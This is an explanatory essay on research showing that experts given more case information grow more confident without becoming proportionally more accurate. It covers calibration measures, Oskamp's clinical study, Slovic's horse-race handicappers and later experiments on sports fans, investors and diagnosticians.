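# When More Case Information Makes Experts More Confident but Not More Accurate

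## What does it mean for confidence to rise without accuracy?

In several psychological studies, experts who received more true information about a case grew steadily more confident in their judgments, but the judgments became little or no more accurate. Stuart Oskamp reported this pattern in 1965 among psychologists reading a patient's history, and Paul Slovic later found it among handicappers, who predict the results of horse races. The finding is easy to misstate because confidence and accuracy both need definitions before anyone can compare them.

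The added information at issue is true, and it bears on the question. False or off-topic material could lead anyone astray. True and relevant facts are another matter: a judge could at worst set them aside and answer as before, so it is odd that receiving them should leave anyone with a less realistic view of his or her own judgment. (A relevant fact may still add little, for example when it repeats what earlier facts implied.)

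### Accuracy, confidence and the gap between them

Accuracy is the share of a judge's answers or predictions that turn out right. Confidence is the probability the judge assigns to his or her own answer being right. Some studies instead ask for a rating on a scale, say from 1 to 6. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that a rating of 4 means little outside its own experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated 70% against how often such answers are right. Researchers who use ratings can therefore show that confidence rose but not that it ended up too high.

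The meaning of a confidence rating also depends on the number of possible answers. With two options, guessing is right half the time, so a judge who picks the more likely answer should never report less than 50% confidence. With five options, guessing is right only one time in five, and a judge who reports 50% is already claiming to know a fair amount.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) defines a judge as calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% turn out true, and the same holds at every other level. If only 70% of those statements are true, the judge is overconfident; if 95% are true, the judge is underconfident. A single answer can't show whether a judge is calibrated, because a good 70% forecast can still turn out wrong. Researchers therefore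 collect many answers, group them by stated confidence (60% to 69%, for instance), and calculate the share of right answers in each group.

Overconfidence, as a single number, is cruder. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, give the usual formula:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. Because the formula averages over all the answers, errors in opposite directions cancel. If a judge reports 90% confidence on fifty questions and 50% on fifty others, and gets 70% right in each group, mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%. Overconfidence is then zero, although the judge's confidence is off by twenty points in both groups. The calibration score that Baranski and Petrusic use avoids this by squaring the gap in each group before averaging. Here the score is 0.04, where 0 would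 be perfect and values above 0.10 are rare. Because the gaps are squared, the score no longer shows whether confidence was too high or too low.

Psychologists also use "overconfidence" in other senses. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish two of them, overplacement (a student thinks she came top when half the class beat her) and overprecision. Researchers usually test overprecision by asking people for a range that should have a 90% chance of containing some unknown number, and the ranges tend to be too narrow. From here on, "overconfidence" always means the gap in the formula above.

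### An example with two files

Suppose a judge reads a short file and answers 100 questions about it, each with two possible answers. She gets 60 right, and her mean confidence is 62%. Her overconfidence is only 62 − 60 = 2 percentage points.

She then reads a much longer file on the same matter and answers the same 100 questions again. This time she gets 61 right, but her mean confidence is 78%, which implies 78 right answers. Her overconfidence is now 78 − 61 = 17 points. Her confidence has risen by 16 points and her accuracy by one, so her overconfidence has grown by 15. She had a good idea of how often she was right after reading the short file, but a much worse one after reading the long file.

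### What a calibrated judge would do

The standard way to work out how much her confidence should have risen is to treat confidence as the probability that the chosen answer is right, given all the evidence the judge has. Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs prove in *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* that if a judge computes this probability correctly, accuracy at each level of confidence equals that level.

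To prove this, we can consider every situation in which the judge would report 80% confidence. The evidence may be a blurred image in one and a thick dossier in another, but in each the chosen answer has an 80% chance of being right, because that is what the reported number means. So the judge's average accuracy over any mix of these situations is also 80%.

The same reasoning covers a whole test. If the judge reports confidence $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$ on $n$ questions, then

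$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n} = \text{mean confidence}.$$

A calibrated judge's mean confidence can rise only as much as their accuracy does. If they give fifty answers with 60% confidence and fifty with 90%, they should get 30 + 45 = 75 right, which matches their mean confidence of 75%. If their mean confidence rises from 62% to 78%, they should therefore get 16 more answers right per hundred.

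New information raises a calibrated judge's average confidence only when it changes some of her answers, and her expected accuracy then rises by the same amount. Suppose she gives answer A a 60% chance over answer B, and one more page is equally likely to raise this to 80% or lower it to 40%. If it rises, she keeps A with 80% confidence, and if it falls, she switches to B with 60% confidence. Her average confidence and her expected accuracy both rise from 60% to 70%. If the page were weaker and moved A to either 70% or 50%, she would never have a reason to switch, and both averages would stay at 60%. A judge who reads the long file, keeps every answer and feels surer of nearly all of them has therefore gained confidence that the evidence can't justify on average.

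Missing this benchmark doesn't by itself show that a judge has made an error, because the proof assumes that her probabilities are the right ones for the world in which she is working. Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, notes that any judge with coherent probabilities must expect herself to be calibrated (by the same sum as above, with her own probabilities put in), but that an outsider needn't share this expectation. In one of his examples, a coin with a 60% bias towards heads lands heads on only 30 of 100 tosses, and everyone who sensibly said 60% each time looks badly overconfident because they were unlucky.

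Another of Dorst's examples is closer to the studies of experts. An urn holds 60 two-headed coins and 40 two-tailed ones, and someone draws a single coin and tosses it ten times. Beforehand, the right confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, yet all ten tosses will come out the same way, so the forecasts will be either all right or all wrong. Questions about one patient or one company can be linked in the same way, because a judge who misreads the basic situation gets many answers wrong at once. A study with many judges and one case therefore collects a lot of data but samples only one situation. Lichtenstein and colleagues had a related worry that a test with few items may happen to include many deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia.

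Selecting cases by difficulty can also make a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. Hangya and colleagues analyse the case where the evidence favours neither option, so accuracy is 50%. Under fairly simple assumptions about noise, the ideal judge's mean confidence on such items is 75%, because noise makes some of them look clear and she cannot tell which. She is still perfectly calibrated across all items, and appears overconfident here only because the researcher sorted the items by a property hidden from her.

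Asking the same judges the same questions before and after they receive more information partly addresses this problem, because an unlucky choice of questions lowers accuracy both times. But the added information might happen to be misleading in the one case studied, and a study needs many cases to rule that out.

### What the averages leave out

A rise in confidence without a rise in accuracy can be an improvement. Suppose the judge had started with 80 right answers and a mean confidence of 70%, and had moved to 81 right answers and 80%. Her confidence would have risen ten times as much as her accuracy, but she would be far better calibrated, because her underconfidence would have fallen from ten points to one. Underconfidence is common on easy questions. Baranski and Petrusic asked ten graduate students to compare the distances of two lines from a central marker, and found them underconfident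 when the difference was easy to see and overconfident when it was hard. People also tend to be underconfident on general knowledge tests once they get more than about 80% right. To show that information inflated confidence, a study therefore has to report how confident people were at the start.

Averages also don't measure discrimination, which is how much more confident a judge is when right than when wrong. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, computes it as mean confidence on correct answers minus mean confidence on incorrect ones. Fleming and Lau describe a hypothetical person who gets 60% of a quiz right and reports 90% confidence in each correct answer and 80% in each error. Her mean confidence is 86%, so she is overconfident by 26 points, but her ratings still distinguish her correct answers from her errors.

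The judge with the long file got 61 of 100 answers right, with a mean confidence of 78%. She may have reported 78% on every question, in which case her confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Or she may have reported 90% on the 61 right answers and about 59% on the 39 wrong ones. Her overconfidence is 17 points either way, but in the second case a colleague who acted only on answers she gave more than 75% confidence would never go wrong. It would be hard to call the long file a waste if it had produced that separation.

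Discrimination and calibration can also respond differently to the same treatment. When Baranski and Petrusic told people after each hard trial whether they had been right, discrimination improved but calibration did not. A calibrated judge may also have no discrimination at all, as when she reports 60% confidence in every answer and gets 60% right. This is one reason calibration does not guarantee good decisions, a limit that the Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) concedes while arguing for calibration as a benchmark.

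### Flat, falling, or rising too little

People who cite this research often confuse three claims: that accuracy stays the same as information grows, that it falls, and that it rises by less than confidence does. The table applies each claim to the judge with the two files, using invented figures. In all three cases, she is 78% confident after reading the long file.

| | Right answers out of 100 | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
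|---|---|---|---|
| Short file | 60 | 62% | 2 points |
| Long file, accuracy flat | 60 | 78% | 18 points |
| Long file, accuracy falls | 55 | 78% | 23 points |
| Long file, accuracy rises by less | 68 | 78% | 10 points |

Most people know the version in which confidence rises while accuracy stays flat, from retellings of Oskamp and Slovic. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) report that basketball fans who learned the names of the teams, in addition to the statistics that everyone received, predicted games less accurately and with more confidence. In *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) summarise their three studies by saying that confidence increases more than accuracy, which allows for some improvement in accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate*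 (2011) lost this distinction when it presented their work as showing that information raises confidence "even if it does not increase the accuracy" of the judgment.

The right response to rising confidence depends on what happens to accuracy. If accuracy falls, there is a case for withholding the extra material. If it stays flat, the material takes time to read and gives false assurance. If it rises from 60 to 68, the judge should have the long file, but her confidence needs correcting.

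Flat accuracy is also the hardest of the three to establish, because it means finding no difference. A judge with a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 independent questions can score between about 50 and 70 by luck alone, so a real gain of five points can go undetected. Asking the same questions twice narrows that range, and so does testing more judges on more cases. Mean confidence usually varies much less from one set of questions to the next, so a small study can easily detect a rise in confidence but miss a modest rise in accuracy that accompanied it.

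## What did the first studies, of psychologists and horse-race handicappers, find?

A psychologist who collects material about a patient eventually feels that she knows him well enough to make a diagnosis and perhaps predict his behaviour. In *Overconfidence in case-study judgments*, Oskamp (1965, reprinted 1982) asked whether her conclusions become more accurate as this feeling grows. Few people had looked closely at the question, though several studies had found psychologists no better than untrained people at judging others, and sometimes worse. Oskamp thought that the relationship between a judge's confidence and accuracy might be a good indicator of expertise.

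### Four readings of one man's life

Oskamp's 32 judges were 8 clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students and 6 undergraduates. They all read, in four stages, about "Joseph Kidd", a pseudonym for a real man whose life another psychologist had already described in print. In the first stage, which was a few lines long, they learned that Kidd was a 29-year-old unmarried war veteran and college graduate who worked for a floral decorating studio. The second covered his childhood, the third his years at school and college, and the fourth his army service and the years after it.

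After each stage the judges answered the same 25 questions about Kidd's behaviour, attitudes and interests. The answers weren't in what they had read, so they had to infer them from their picture of him. One question was about how he behaved among familiar company at college, with options that ranged from keeping aloof to playing the clown. Each question had five options, so the confidence scale ran from 20%, for a pure guess, to 100%.

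| Material read so far | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few lines on his circumstances | 26.0% | 33.2% | 7.2 points |
| Childhood added | 23.0% | 39.2% | 16.2 points |
| School and college added | 28.4% | 46.0% | 17.6 points |
| Army and later life added | 27.8% | 52.8% | 25.0 points |

The average judge began with 6.5 right answers out of 25 and finished with just under 7. Mean confidence corresponded to about 8 right answers at the start and 13 at the end. Confidence rose by six or seven percentage points at every stage, including the two at which accuracy fell. The judges were already somewhat overconfident after the first few lines, so the rise can't have been a correction of earlier underconfidence.

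The individual results show the same pattern. Between the first stage and the last, 14 judges became more accurate, 12 became less accurate and 6 did not change, roughly as one would expect if the extra pages had no effect on accuracy. Yet all but two judges became more confident. By the last stage, more than 90% were overconfident, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

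Oskamp also counted how many answers the judges changed. On average, a calibrated judge becomes more confident only by switching to better answers. These judges changed about 13 of their 25 answers after reading about Kidd's childhood, about 11 after the school and college years, and about 8 after the final stage. Each judge made about 33 changes in all, but the average net gain was less than half a correct answer. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another or cancelled each other out. The decline in changes suggests that the judges were settling on a view of Kidd. At the final stage they kept about two-thirds of their answers and felt surer of them.

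The three groups of judges did not differ significantly, but they were too small to show that clinical training made no difference. With 8 psychologists and 6 undergraduates, a gap of two questions in 25 could easily arise by luck, and luck could just as easily hide a real advantage of that size. Only a quarter of the judges in this famous study of experts were practising professionals.

### How much the Kidd study can bear

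Oskamp's 32 judges averaged nearly 28%, which was not significantly better than the 20% expected by chance. They all answered the same 25 questions about the same man, so a few easy questions could have raised the average. If everyone had found two questions obvious and guessed at the other 23, the average score would have been 26.4%. The study therefore offers little evidence that the judges could read Kidd's personality at any stage.

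The judges' accuracy may have stayed flat because they failed to use helpful evidence, or because a few pages of biography don't reveal how a man jokes with his friends, in which case no reader could have improved much. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right. Either way, the judges were wrong to grow more confident.

A later set of experiments suggests that this distinction matters. Fischhoff and Slovic (1978), in *A Little Learning*, asked paid volunteers recruited through a student newspaper to tell European handwriting from American. Everyone first spent five minutes with ten samples, which were correctly labeled for one group and unlabeled for the other. On ten new samples, the volunteers who had seen no labels got 53% right with a mean confidence of 64.5%, while those who had seen labels got 77% right with a mean confidence of 74.5%. The labels eliminated overconfidence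 by raising accuracy 24 points and confidence only 10.

The same thing happened when volunteers learned from eight labelled cases to sort descriptions of stomach ulcers into malignant and benign. Their accuracy was 18 points higher than without labels, and their confidence was 10 points higher. Fischhoff and Slovic had hoped to show that a little learning makes people overconfident. They had chosen both tasks because they thought nobody could learn them, but the volunteers learned both.

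The comparison is loose, because labelled examples teach a judge how to read cases in general, while Oskamp's extra pages only added information about one case. Still, it shows that learning something relevant doesn't always raise people's confidence more than their accuracy. Confidence may rise more than accuracy mainly when the task leaves people little room to improve.

Another worry is that some of the growth in overconfidence may come from the way the test was built. Oskamp wrote the wrong options to be seductive, and a test full of plausible wrong answers will make almost anyone look overconfident. That alone would explain a high level of overconfidence but not its growth, since the questions were the same at all four stages. But a wrong option is seductive because it fits what the reader knows about Kidd. A reader who knows only his age and job has little for it to fit, while a fuller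 history can give it more support.

The study also used only one case, Kidd's, so the judges may have tended to get the same questions right or wrong. Kidd was a fairly normal man, and psychologists who work with patients may expect a life history to show more disturbance than his did.

The judges may also have assumed that the task was feasible because a researcher had set it. Fischhoff and Slovic suspected this of their own volunteers, who had to say whether small drawings by children came from Europe or Asia. The volunteers got little more than half right, with a mean confidence of about 67%. Fischhoff and Slovic then told new volunteers that the task might well be impossible, and invited them to answer 50% throughout if they felt wholly uncertain. Only 6 of 76 did so, and mean confidence fell by just four or five points. If Oskamp's judges were similar, a warning would have removed only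 a small part of their overconfidence.

Oskamp foresaw the complaint that his task was unrepresentative of clinical work. He replied that, however strange the task or untypical the case, the ratings showed the judges becoming convinced that they understood Kidd better and better. This is a fair reply, because a psychologist who found the questions strange had good reason to report low confidence, and the scale let her go as low as 20%. But it supports only the direction of the result, and does not justify expecting a gap of 25 points among clinicians answering the kind of question they deal with every week.

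### The handicappers

Horse racing avoids several of these problems because there are many races and psychologists don't have to devise the correct answers. Slovic described a study of expert handicappers to investment professionals in a May 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. (Some later writers cite the work as Slovic and Corrigan.) The talk was about why people stray from rules they have set for themselves, which he attributed to shifting goals, systematic bias and random error.

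Slovic presented the handicappers as an example of random error. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on the website Daily Speculations, reproduces long extracts in which Slovic explains that he was studying the strain of information overload and had no particular interest in racing. He thought handicapping resembled investment analysis because both require a skilled person to combine many figures. He mentioned the finding that made the study famous, about accuracy and confidence, to his audience as an aside before he moved on to inconsistency.

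The Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter Richards Heuer wrote for intelligence analysts, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 variables from a typical past-performance chart, the table that racing papers print for each horse. The variables included the weight the horse would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since the horse's last race. Each man marked the five variables he would want if he could have only five, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40.

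The handicappers were then given 40 real past races, disguised so that nobody could recognise the horses. For each race, a handicapper saw the five variables he had chosen, predicted the first five finishers in order, and stated his confidence from 0 to 100%. He then repeated this for the same races with 10, 20 and 40 variables.

On average the handicappers were as accurate with five variables as with 40. In the extracts, Slovic gives no percentages and refers his listeners to a graph in their handout. The usual figures come from later summaries such as *Additional information*, an online teaching text, which concerns the handicappers' choice of winner in races of ten horses:

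| Variables per horse | Winners picked | Mean confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 19% | 2 points |
| 10 | 17% | 24% | 7 points |
| 40 | 17% | over 30% | over 13 points |

Random guessing would pick the winner of a ten-horse race 10% of the time, so the handicappers did better than chance. With five variables, their confidence was also realistic, unlike that of Oskamp's judges, who were overconfident from the start. With 40 variables, a typical handicapper expected to pick at least 12 winners in 40 races but picked about 7.

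Slovic warned that the flat average was somewhat misleading. As they received more variables, all eight handicappers grew more confident, but three became less accurate, two became more accurate, and three stayed about the same.

He then turned to his main subject, the handicappers' consistency. They had judged some races twice, so he could compare their two rankings of the same race. He counted how often a handicapper changed his choice of winner, how many of the five places changed, and how far the horses moved in total. By all three measures the handicappers were considerably inconsistent, and they were more inconsistent with many variables than with few.

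So handicappers with a full chart were more confident in rankings they were less likely to reproduce. I think this inconsistency is harder to blame on bad luck than their failure to become more accurate, because it doesn't depend on which horses won.

### What the racing study can bear

Each handicapper first saw the five variables he most wanted, so the next five were, by his own estimate, less useful, and the last twenty less useful still. Many were probably redundant as well. Someone who already knows how often a horse won last year learns little more from how often it finished in the first three. Diminishing returns were therefore built into the design. The study shows only that handicappers gained nothing measurable beyond the five variables they thought best, not that 40 facts about a horse are worth no more than any five.

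The order of the variables helps to explain why the handicappers' accuracy stayed flat, but it makes their rise in confidence harder to excuse. They had ranked the variables themselves, so they had reason to know that the later ones mattered less. If a handicapper's first five variables contained nearly everything useful in the chart, his confidence should have stayed near 19% as he received the rest.

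The study was also small. Each handicapper picked about seven winners in 40 races, and someone with a steady 17% chance per race could pick anywhere from 2 to 11 by luck. The split between those who improved and those who got worse is therefore almost no evidence about whether some experts handle information better than others. Even the average is imprecise, because all eight men judged the same races.

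The study could easily have missed a real improvement from 17% to 20%, because it would have meant only about one extra winner per handicapper. Yet a serious bettor would be glad to have nearly a fifth more winners. An improvement big enough to match the rise in confidence would have meant about five extra winners per handicapper, which Slovic could hardly have missed. His data therefore support the claim that confidence rose more than accuracy much more strongly than the claim that accuracy didn't change.

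The handicapper data were also preliminary. Slovic said in his talk that he and his colleagues were still conducting the study, and Heuer's chapter cited the talk as an unpublished manuscript a quarter of a century later. Many people repeat the finding, but it rests on a graph in a handout. It ought to have a full report that shows how the results varied across races and handicappers.

The setting differed from real betting too. The disguise kept the handicappers from remembering results, but it also kept them from using what they knew about particular horses. They stated percentages instead of betting money.

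Fischhoff and Slovic also tested novices on horse racing. Their volunteers saw 26 facts about each of the top three finishers in a race and had to pick the winner, so a guess would be right a third of the time. Volunteers who had first studied ten races with the winners marked were right 41.5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 60%. Those who had studied the same races without the winners marked were right 39.1% of the time, with a mean confidence of 65%. The two groups were therefore overconfident by 19 and 26 points, compared with two points for the handicappers with five variables. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but expertise seems to have given the handicappers a sense of their own limits, and they seem to have lost part of it as they received more variables.

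### Two designs with different faults

Oskamp's study and Slovic's mostly have different weaknesses, so together they are more persuasive than either alone. Slovic used 40 races, compared with Oskamp's single case. Oskamp's judges were close to guessing, but Slovic's handicappers clearly beat chance, so their accuracy could have fallen as well as risen. Oskamp's questions also had tempting wrong answers, which have no counterpart in a horse race. Slovic's handicappers saw the best information first, whereas Oskamp's judges read about Kidd's life in chronological order. The pages about his adult years came last, and accuracy didn't rise there either, though one might have expected those pages to be among the most useful for describing him at 29.

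A flaw in both studies is that the same people answered the same questions four times, with more to read each time. A psychologist may feel surer the fourth time she considers a question, whatever she has read in between. She may also take the repeated request for a rating as a hint that her confidence should have changed. Oskamp had no comparison group that read the opening lines about Kidd and then answered four times with nothing new to read, so he could not separate the effect of the material from the effect of being asked again.

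Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments avoided repeated testing by comparing separate groups that each took the test once. Their results suggest that extra information does not always raise confidence. On the tasks that turned out to be nearly impossible, volunteers who had studied solved examples were no more confident than those who had not. They were five points less confident about the horses and three points less confident when predicting whether share prices would rise or fall.

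Fischhoff and Slovic suggest that solved examples may encourage people who find a rule that seems to work, but may also discourage them by showing that the signs they trusted do not pick out the winners. Kidd's history and the racing charts could not discourage Oskamp's judges and Slovic's handicappers in this way, because these materials gave them more facts about the case at hand but no solved cases on which to test their ideas.

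## Do later experiments confirm the result?

In most later experiments, people who learned more about a case gained more confidence than accuracy. Accuracy rose in some experiments, fell in others and stayed flat in others, and in some, people became less sure as they learned more. The results depended largely on what kind of information people received and how the researchers asked about confidence.

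### Sports fans

The closest successor to Slovic's racing study is about American college football. Tsai and colleagues asked people who knew the sport well to predict the winner and the margin of victory in a number of games, without telling them which colleges were playing. According to the psychologist Art Markman, writing on The Health Care Blog, the fans first saw six statistics about each team's season so far, such as the average number of yards it had gained. They made their prediction and stated their confidence in it. They then received six more statistics at a time and judged the same game again, until they had made five judgments and seen 30 statistics.

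With six statistics, the fans picked the right winner about 63% of the time, and their mean confidence was about 68%. With 30, their accuracy rose to 67% and their mean confidence to 79%, so their overconfidence grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

The extra statistics did make the fans more accurate, so their only mistake was that their confidence rose too much. It is hard to say, though, whether a four-point gain in accuracy is small for 24 more statistics. A team that gains many yards also tends to score many points, so the later statistics may have been largely redundant, and even a good statistical formula might have improved little with them.

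Hall and colleagues found that basketball fans were more confident but less accurate in predicting the winners of games when they knew the teams' names. In four experiments using games from a National Basketball Association season, all participants saw each team's win record and the half-time score, and half also saw the names. Fans who knew the names did worse because they relied less on the statistics. Some of their errors came from a tendency to bet on the more familiar team even when the statistics favoured its opponent. For example, a fan would normally pick a team that has the better record and leads by ten points at half-time, but he may change his mind if he learns that the other team is famous.

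In one experiment, the fans bet real money. Those who knew the names earned less than those who didn't, but still believed the names had improved their predictions. So the prospect of losing money did not make them ignore the names.

A team's name is relevant because it can remind a fan of an injured star or a good coach, which the win record may not yet reflect. A fan could in principle predict slightly better by giving the name a small weight. The basketball fans gave it too much weight, and too little to evidence that predicted the result better. Tsai and colleagues' football fans couldn't make this mistake, since they never learned the names and their extra statistics were of the same kind as the ones they already had. That may be why accuracy rose a little in the football study and fell in the basketball study.

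### When more information makes people less sure

All these fans rated how sure they were of a particular answer. When researchers ask for a range instead, people tend to give one that is too narrow, which is called overprecision. Moore and Healy report that people's 90% ranges contain the right number less than half the time, but overprecision does not seem to grow as people learn more.

Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, varied how much people knew about a set of similar quantities. Some people gave a single best estimate of each quantity. Others gave a 90% range, which they thought had a 5% chance of being too low and a 5% chance of being too high to include the true value. The ranges were too narrow, as usual. But people with more information gave wider ranges and more accurate predictions, so they were less overprecise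 than people who knew little.

Wider ranges were an improvement here, but they are a strange response to learning more. If $X$ is the unknown quantity and $I$ is the new information, a standard result in probability says that

$$\text{Var}(X) = \text{E}[\text{Var}(X \mid I)] + \text{Var}(\text{E}[X \mid I]).$$

The left side is a judge's uncertainty before she learns $I$. The first term on the right is her average uncertainty afterward, and the second is how much her best estimate varies with what she learns. Since the second term can't be negative, information can't increase a coherent judge's uncertainty on average, although one surprising fact may increase it. More information should also make her best estimates vary more from case to case, because someone who knows almost nothing should always guess something near the average.

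Peterson and Pitz found the opposite. People who had little information gave both more extreme estimates and narrower ranges. They seem to have given too much weight to the little evidence they had, and more evidence partly corrected this.

Two years later, the same researchers found that whether more information raises or lowers confidence depends on how one asks. Their four experiments in *Confidence, Uncertainty, and the Use of Information* (1988) distinguished confidence, meaning people's belief that a given prediction was correct, from uncertainty, meaning their beliefs about which values were possible. With more information, people became more confident in their predictions but also more uncertain about the quantity.

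To see how this could happen, suppose someone must predict how many games a baseball team will win, and knows only that it bats well. She guesses 100 and thinks anything from 95 to 105 is likely. She then learns that its pitching is weak and that two good players are returning from injury. She can now imagine a poor season too, so she widens her range to 80 to 105. Yet she may trust her best guess more than before, because she knows more about the team. Peterson and Pitz proposed a similar explanation, in which people use information to think of possible outcomes when they judge uncertainty, but to evaluate one hypothesis when they judge confidence.

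The 1986 result therefore limits the earlier findings without contradicting them. Oskamp's judges, Slovic's handicappers and the football fans all rated their confidence in an answer they had just given. If they had stated ranges instead, they might have looked less overconfident, or at least not more so as they received more information.

*Information Illusion* (Oehler, Horn and Wendt, 2025) reports an experiment on investing that found a similar difference between feeling informed and being sure. In it, 196 business students, standing in for ordinary investors, forecast the prices of three stocks three months ahead. For one stock they saw only a price chart and past returns. For another they also saw figures from the company's accounts, such as total assets and operating profit. For the third they saw all of this plus the number of employees, the location of the headquarters and some general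 remarks about risk. The best forecasters won small cash prizes.

| Information on the stock | "I have all the relevant information" (0 to 10) | Expected volatility, from the students' ranges | Average estimate of the chance of winning a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and past returns | 4.04 | 7.3% | 26.6% |
| Company accounts added | 5.19 | 7.1% | 24.8% |
| Other company facts added | 5.71 | 7.5% | 23.7% |

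When students received more material about a stock, they felt better informed but did not forecast it more accurately. The volatility figures come from the students' 90% ranges around their forecasts, which did not narrow with more material. The amount they expected to win even fell slightly, though it remained far too high. With the least material, the average student expected to win €3.88, when a fair share of the prize money was €0.75. The fall came mainly from the students who were least overconfident on a separate test.

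The students' falling hopes of winning are weak evidence that they trusted their forecasts less. To win, a student had to beat others who had the same material, and may have thought they would make better use of the accounts. The stock with the least information also always came first, so some of the change may have come from practice or fatigue. But the students' ranges stayed about the same width, which fits Peterson and Pitz's finding that feeling well informed need not make people's ranges narrower.

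The investing study also tests a slightly different claim from the others. It suggests that much of the added material may well have been irrelevant to the price, and compares it to a placebo. Knowing the location of a company's headquarters wouldn't have improved anyone's forecast, and three-month stock prices are extremely hard to predict anyway. The study is good evidence that people mistake quantity for relevance, but it can't show that they misuse relevant facts.

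### Clinicians and student diagnosticians

Few of the people in these experiments were professionals judging the kind of case they deal with at work. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) comes closer to that situation. It combined 36 studies from 1970 to 2011 in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health or personality and rated their confidence. Oskamp's study predates them, so this is largely separate evidence about clinicians, the group he was interested in.

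More confident clinicians tended to be slightly more accurate. The average correlation was 0.15, with a margin of error from 0.06 to 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If confidence and accuracy both followed a bell curve, a clinician with above-median confidence would have about a 55% chance of having above-median accuracy.

Miller and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence is better calibrated than scholars had assumed. However, a correlation between confidence and accuracy is closer to a measure of discrimination than of calibration, because it would stay the same if every clinician's confidence rose by 20 points. Clinicians could therefore be very overconfident whether the correlation was 0.15 or 0.9. The result does count against the idea that a clinician's confidence is worthless as a guide, but it doesn't show whether clinicians are too confident on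 average or whether more case information makes them more so.

In the meta-analysis, the link between confidence and accuracy was weakest in studies with repeated judgments, as one would expect if confidence rises over successive judgments for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Miller and colleagues also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if they reported a weak or negative link, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.15.

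"More information" can mean more facts about the case or more background knowledge for interpreting them. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (Hong, Son and Kim, 2026) varied both. In the study, 86 undergraduates diagnosed hypothetical patients with illnesses such as measles, mumps and meningitis. They saw the symptoms in three stages, and after each stage they chose among four illnesses and rated their confidence from 25% (a guess) to 100%. Thirty students had no help, 27 spent five minutes beforehand with a sheet listing illnesses and their symptoms, and 29 could consult the sheet throughout.

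The five-minute briefing did more harm than good. In the first experiment, the briefed students were about 9 percentage points less accurate than either of the other groups. They were also the most overconfident at every stage:

| Overconfidence, in percentage points | No sheet | Sheet for five minutes | Sheet throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First symptoms | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| More symptoms added | 14 | 36 | 8 |
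| Last symptoms added | 23 | 37 | 3 |

The briefed students were 16 points more overconfident than those with no sheet, averaged over the stages and adjusted for differences between students and cases. Their accuracy was 9 points lower, so their confidence must have been only about 7 points higher.

Hong and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the students with the open sheet and those with no sheet, although Nebel, in *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence*, tells teachers that the students with the open sheet performed best. The open sheet did improve calibration. Students who had it were 11 points less overconfident than those with no sheet, and because their accuracy was the same, they must have been about 11 points less confident. Perhaps they could see how many illnesses begin with a fever, while the briefed students remembered one or two that fitted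 and stopped there. Hong and colleagues can't confirm this, since they didn't record how often anyone looked at the sheet.

The same students then diagnosed six new patients, but could now stop before seeing all the symptoms. The three groups no longer differed in accuracy, though the briefed students remained the most overconfident. At the first opportunity, the briefed students asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. Misplaced confidence can therefore stop people from collecting evidence that might correct it. The second experiment only partly replicates the first because every student stayed in the same group.

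The study doesn't clearly replicate Oskamp's finding about extra case facts. Across all the students in the first experiment, overconfidence rose from 15 points to 21 as the symptoms accumulated. This is close to the rise among the football fans, but the results varied too much for Hong and colleagues to rule out chance. In the second experiment, overconfidence rose from 18 to 21. Accuracy did not change significantly in either experiment. Readers could take these results as mild support for the effect or as a failure to replicate it, depending on what they already believed.

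The harm from a short briefing resembles a pattern in surveys of scientific knowledge. *Some scientific knowledge is a dangerous thing* (2019) counts a wrong answer as more confident than a "don't know", since the person could have admitted ignorance. In all 34 countries surveyed, "don't know" answers fell faster than knowledge grew. But the surveys compared different people with different amounts of schooling, and some may simply have been more willing to guess. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned students to groups, so their result is better evidence that a little knowledge can itself cause overconfidence.

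### Are hard questions to blame?

The hard-easy effect is the tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Part of it follows from arithmetic and can be explained without a theory of how people process information badly. Juslin, Winman and Olsson note that overconfidence has inspired many such theories, for instance that people recall mainly the evidence that supports their answer.

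Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of being right on any question and always reports 60% confidence. She takes two tests of 100 questions each and, by luck, gets 55 right on one and 65 on the other. A researcher who calls the first test hard and the second easy will find her overconfident by 5 points on the hard test and underconfident by 5 on the easy one, even though her confidence matches her true chance of being right. Overconfidence is measured as confidence minus accuracy, so anything that lowers measured accuracy also raises measured overconfidence.

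This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gaps in several of these studies. Oskamp's questions were so hard that his judges did barely better than guessing. Hong and colleagues kept only the cases that 40% to 60% of people had diagnosed correctly in a trial run. We can't tell from either study how overconfident the same people would be on an ordinary mix of questions.

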